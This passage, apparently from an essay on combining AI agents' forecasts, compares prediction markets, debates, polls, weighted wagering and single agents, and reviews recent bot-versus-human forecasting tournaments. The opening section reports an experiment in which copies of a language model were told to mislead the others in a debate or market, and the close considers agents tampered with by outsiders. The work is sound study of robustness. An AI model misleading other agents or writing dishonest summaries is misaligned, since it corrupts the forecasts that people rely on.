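Begin and colleagues compared three ways of using copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the questions about misconceptions described earlier. One was a debate in which ten agents each answered with reasons, read the others' answers and answered again. The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer from two options as the number of agents told to mislead the others increased.

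| Misleading agents out of ten | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

One honest agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. The market was never that accurate, and the debate was more accurate only when nine of the ten agents were honest. With nine misleading agents, the market beat the debate, which did worse than tossing a coin. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread faster than the honest agents can correct them.

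Most of the market's figures have a margin of error of about five points either way, so its shortfall against the debate with one misleading agent is barely distinguishable from chance. The market's advantage when most agents mislead is better supported, but 59.6% is poor when one trustworthy copy scores 70.2%. The comparison also leaves out a simple vote among the ten agents. Because the copies' errors were so closely correlated, a vote of ten honest copies would probably have scored about the same as one of them.

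More interaction doesn't reliably help either. When a single agent revised its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy on these questions fell by about nine points.

### Averaging several models

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. It also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, which made them 17% to 28% more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. An agent in a market has to make a similar adjustment each time it sees a price, and these older models did so less accurately than a simple average.

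Later evidence suggests that a few good forecasters are better than many. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 automated forecasters, or bots, and compared the median forecast of the best bots with that of ten professional human forecasters. On a scale where zero means a tie with the professionals, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did steadily worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, and all 274 together scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). An organiser with a record of past forecasts can drop the weak agents, whereas a market removes them only by letting them lose their money.

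### How good AI forecasters are now

AI forecasters have also improved quickly in these tournaments. The team of top bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The professionals' lead in the latest round is far too small to rule out a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

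In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A system built by the company Cassi also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledges this problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

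The Metaculus Cup avoids the objection because people and machines forecast the same questions at the same time. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August a bot led the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. By November, Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) thought that AI forecasters matched or beat the best people on standard questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised systems.

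Market prices are a tougher standard. On ForecastBench, forecasters see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none did reliably better. That comparison is harsh because the later price reflects ten more days of news and the entries include older models. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also scored no better than a forecaster who repeated the older price.

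Without the market price, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With it they scored 68.1, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average their changes made it worse. The superforecasters and Cassi's system scored about five points above the unchanged price, so good forecasters can improve on it.

Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, also found Polymarket's prices more accurate than any of the models he tested or any combination of them, in both busy and quiet markets. Mixing the models' forecasts with the price was sometimes as accurate as the price alone, but not on new data.

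Comparing models with a market's closing price can be unfair to the models, because that price reflects news up to the last minute. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the price on the day its training data ended.

Some agents beat the market. One founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his agent had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because the easy profits were gone and similar agents had begun to compete with his.

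None of this compares a market of AI agents with a poll of the same agents. The prices come mostly from people's trades and pool information that a few models reading the news may lack. Where a good price already exists, the owner of fifty agents should start from it. Most questions she cares about will have no such price, so she must choose between polling her agents and building a market for them.

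### What a market could add

An LMSR pays only for information that the price doesn't yet reflect, while a poll that pays by Brier score rewards an agent that copies a good forecast almost as well as the agent that produced it. This matters when someone has to decide whether to pay for a report, or when agents belong to people who want to be paid. But a poll can also score each forecast against the one before it, which is how Hanson's market scoring rule began. Someone who owns the agents can measure what each one contributes by leaving it out and recalculating the combined forecast, as Aitchison and colleagues did with their five forecasts. She doesn't need to pay her own agents, and she can decide which reports are worth the computing.

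A market also moves money, and with it influence, towards agents that have been right. This works well only when many questions have settled and profits reflect skill more than luck. Among ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. One large bet can decide a trader's earnings, while a single question has a limited effect on an average Brier score. People who reached the top 2% through markets did later forecast as well as those who reached it through polls, so profits do identify talent at the very top. But an owner who keeps the agents' scores can use them to weight the agents' forecasts directly.

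A market has an advantage over a plain average because its organiser doesn't have to judge who knows what. A plain average gives an agent that has read the crucial document the same weight as each of seven that haven't. Luo and colleagues tested this with eight copies of one medical model answering questions about research papers. For each question, one copy read the relevant abstract. The plain average was right 67.2% of the time, against 87.6% for a copy with the abstract.

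Their solution is halfway between a poll and a market. Each agent reports a probability and a wager, once, and the platform averages the probabilities using the wagers as weights. An agent's payment is

wager × (its score − the others' average score − c × wager),

where the average is weighted by the others' wagers and c is a constant that discourages large wagers. An agent that expects to beat the others by A does best to wager A/2c, and one that expects to do worse wagers nothing. Honest forecasts are best whatever the other agents do, and the organiser's possible loss has a fixed limit, as in an LMSR. With eight copies, the method was right 87.1% of the time, almost as often as the copy that had read the abstract.

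The wagers worked because small networks attached to the models had learned, from many questions with known answers, when a model was likely to do well. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these learned wagers. Luo and colleagues built a forecasting test in which good evidence often makes the correct forecast less certain. When one of 12 copies had the evidence, a plain average of their forecasts was 40.8 points from the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100. Weighting by confidence increased the error to 44.6 points because the uninformed copies were more confident.

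In this test, the wagers brought the error down to 24.0 points, but a method that could read all the models' internal states brought it down to 7.9. With only four copies, the errors were much closer, at 8.7 and 6.5 points. An organiser who controls every agent therefore has little reason to infer from bets which agent is informed, since she gave out the documents and already knows.

The case for a market is strongest when the agents have different owners who don't trust one another. A drug company, an insurer and a hedge fund might each let an agent trade on their private information without letting anyone else read their files. The event needs a clear outcome, someone has to fund the subsidy, and traders shouldn't gain by waiting. Luo's wagering method would also protect the files. Its agents report only once, so they can't mislead one another through early trades, but they can't learn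 from one another either. If two owners hold pieces of evidence that matter only in combination, a weighted average will miss the answer, while a market might find it.

A market also reveals what its traders have found. Atanasov and colleagues quote Hal Varian, who said Google dropped one of its internal markets because the questions worth asking were so sensitive that "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". A poll can hide the combined forecast from its contributors, which a company may prefer if its evidence is worth more elsewhere than the subsidy pays.

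Many useful questions never settle, so a market can't pay out on them. Alexander's example is whether voting for one party would harm the economy, rather than whether a bad economy would lead people to vote for it. An agent can answer such a question in minutes, and one commercial AI forecaster charged $8 for a researched forecast with 212 sources. An organiser can choose agents by their record on questions that do settle, though their skill may not carry over to those that don't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

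For an owner who controls all the agents, the strongest alternative to a market is a single agent that reads everything. Qian's single copy of Claude Opus 4.8 combined separate signals far better than Galanis's traders did through a price. If fifty agents each hold a thousand pages, the material won't fit in one prompt, but each agent can write a summary, and a page of notes conveys far more than a price does. This works only if the agents write honest summaries. If the owner suspects that outsiders have tampered with most of her agents, Begin's results suggest that a market would hold up better than a debate, although one agent she could trust would do better than either.
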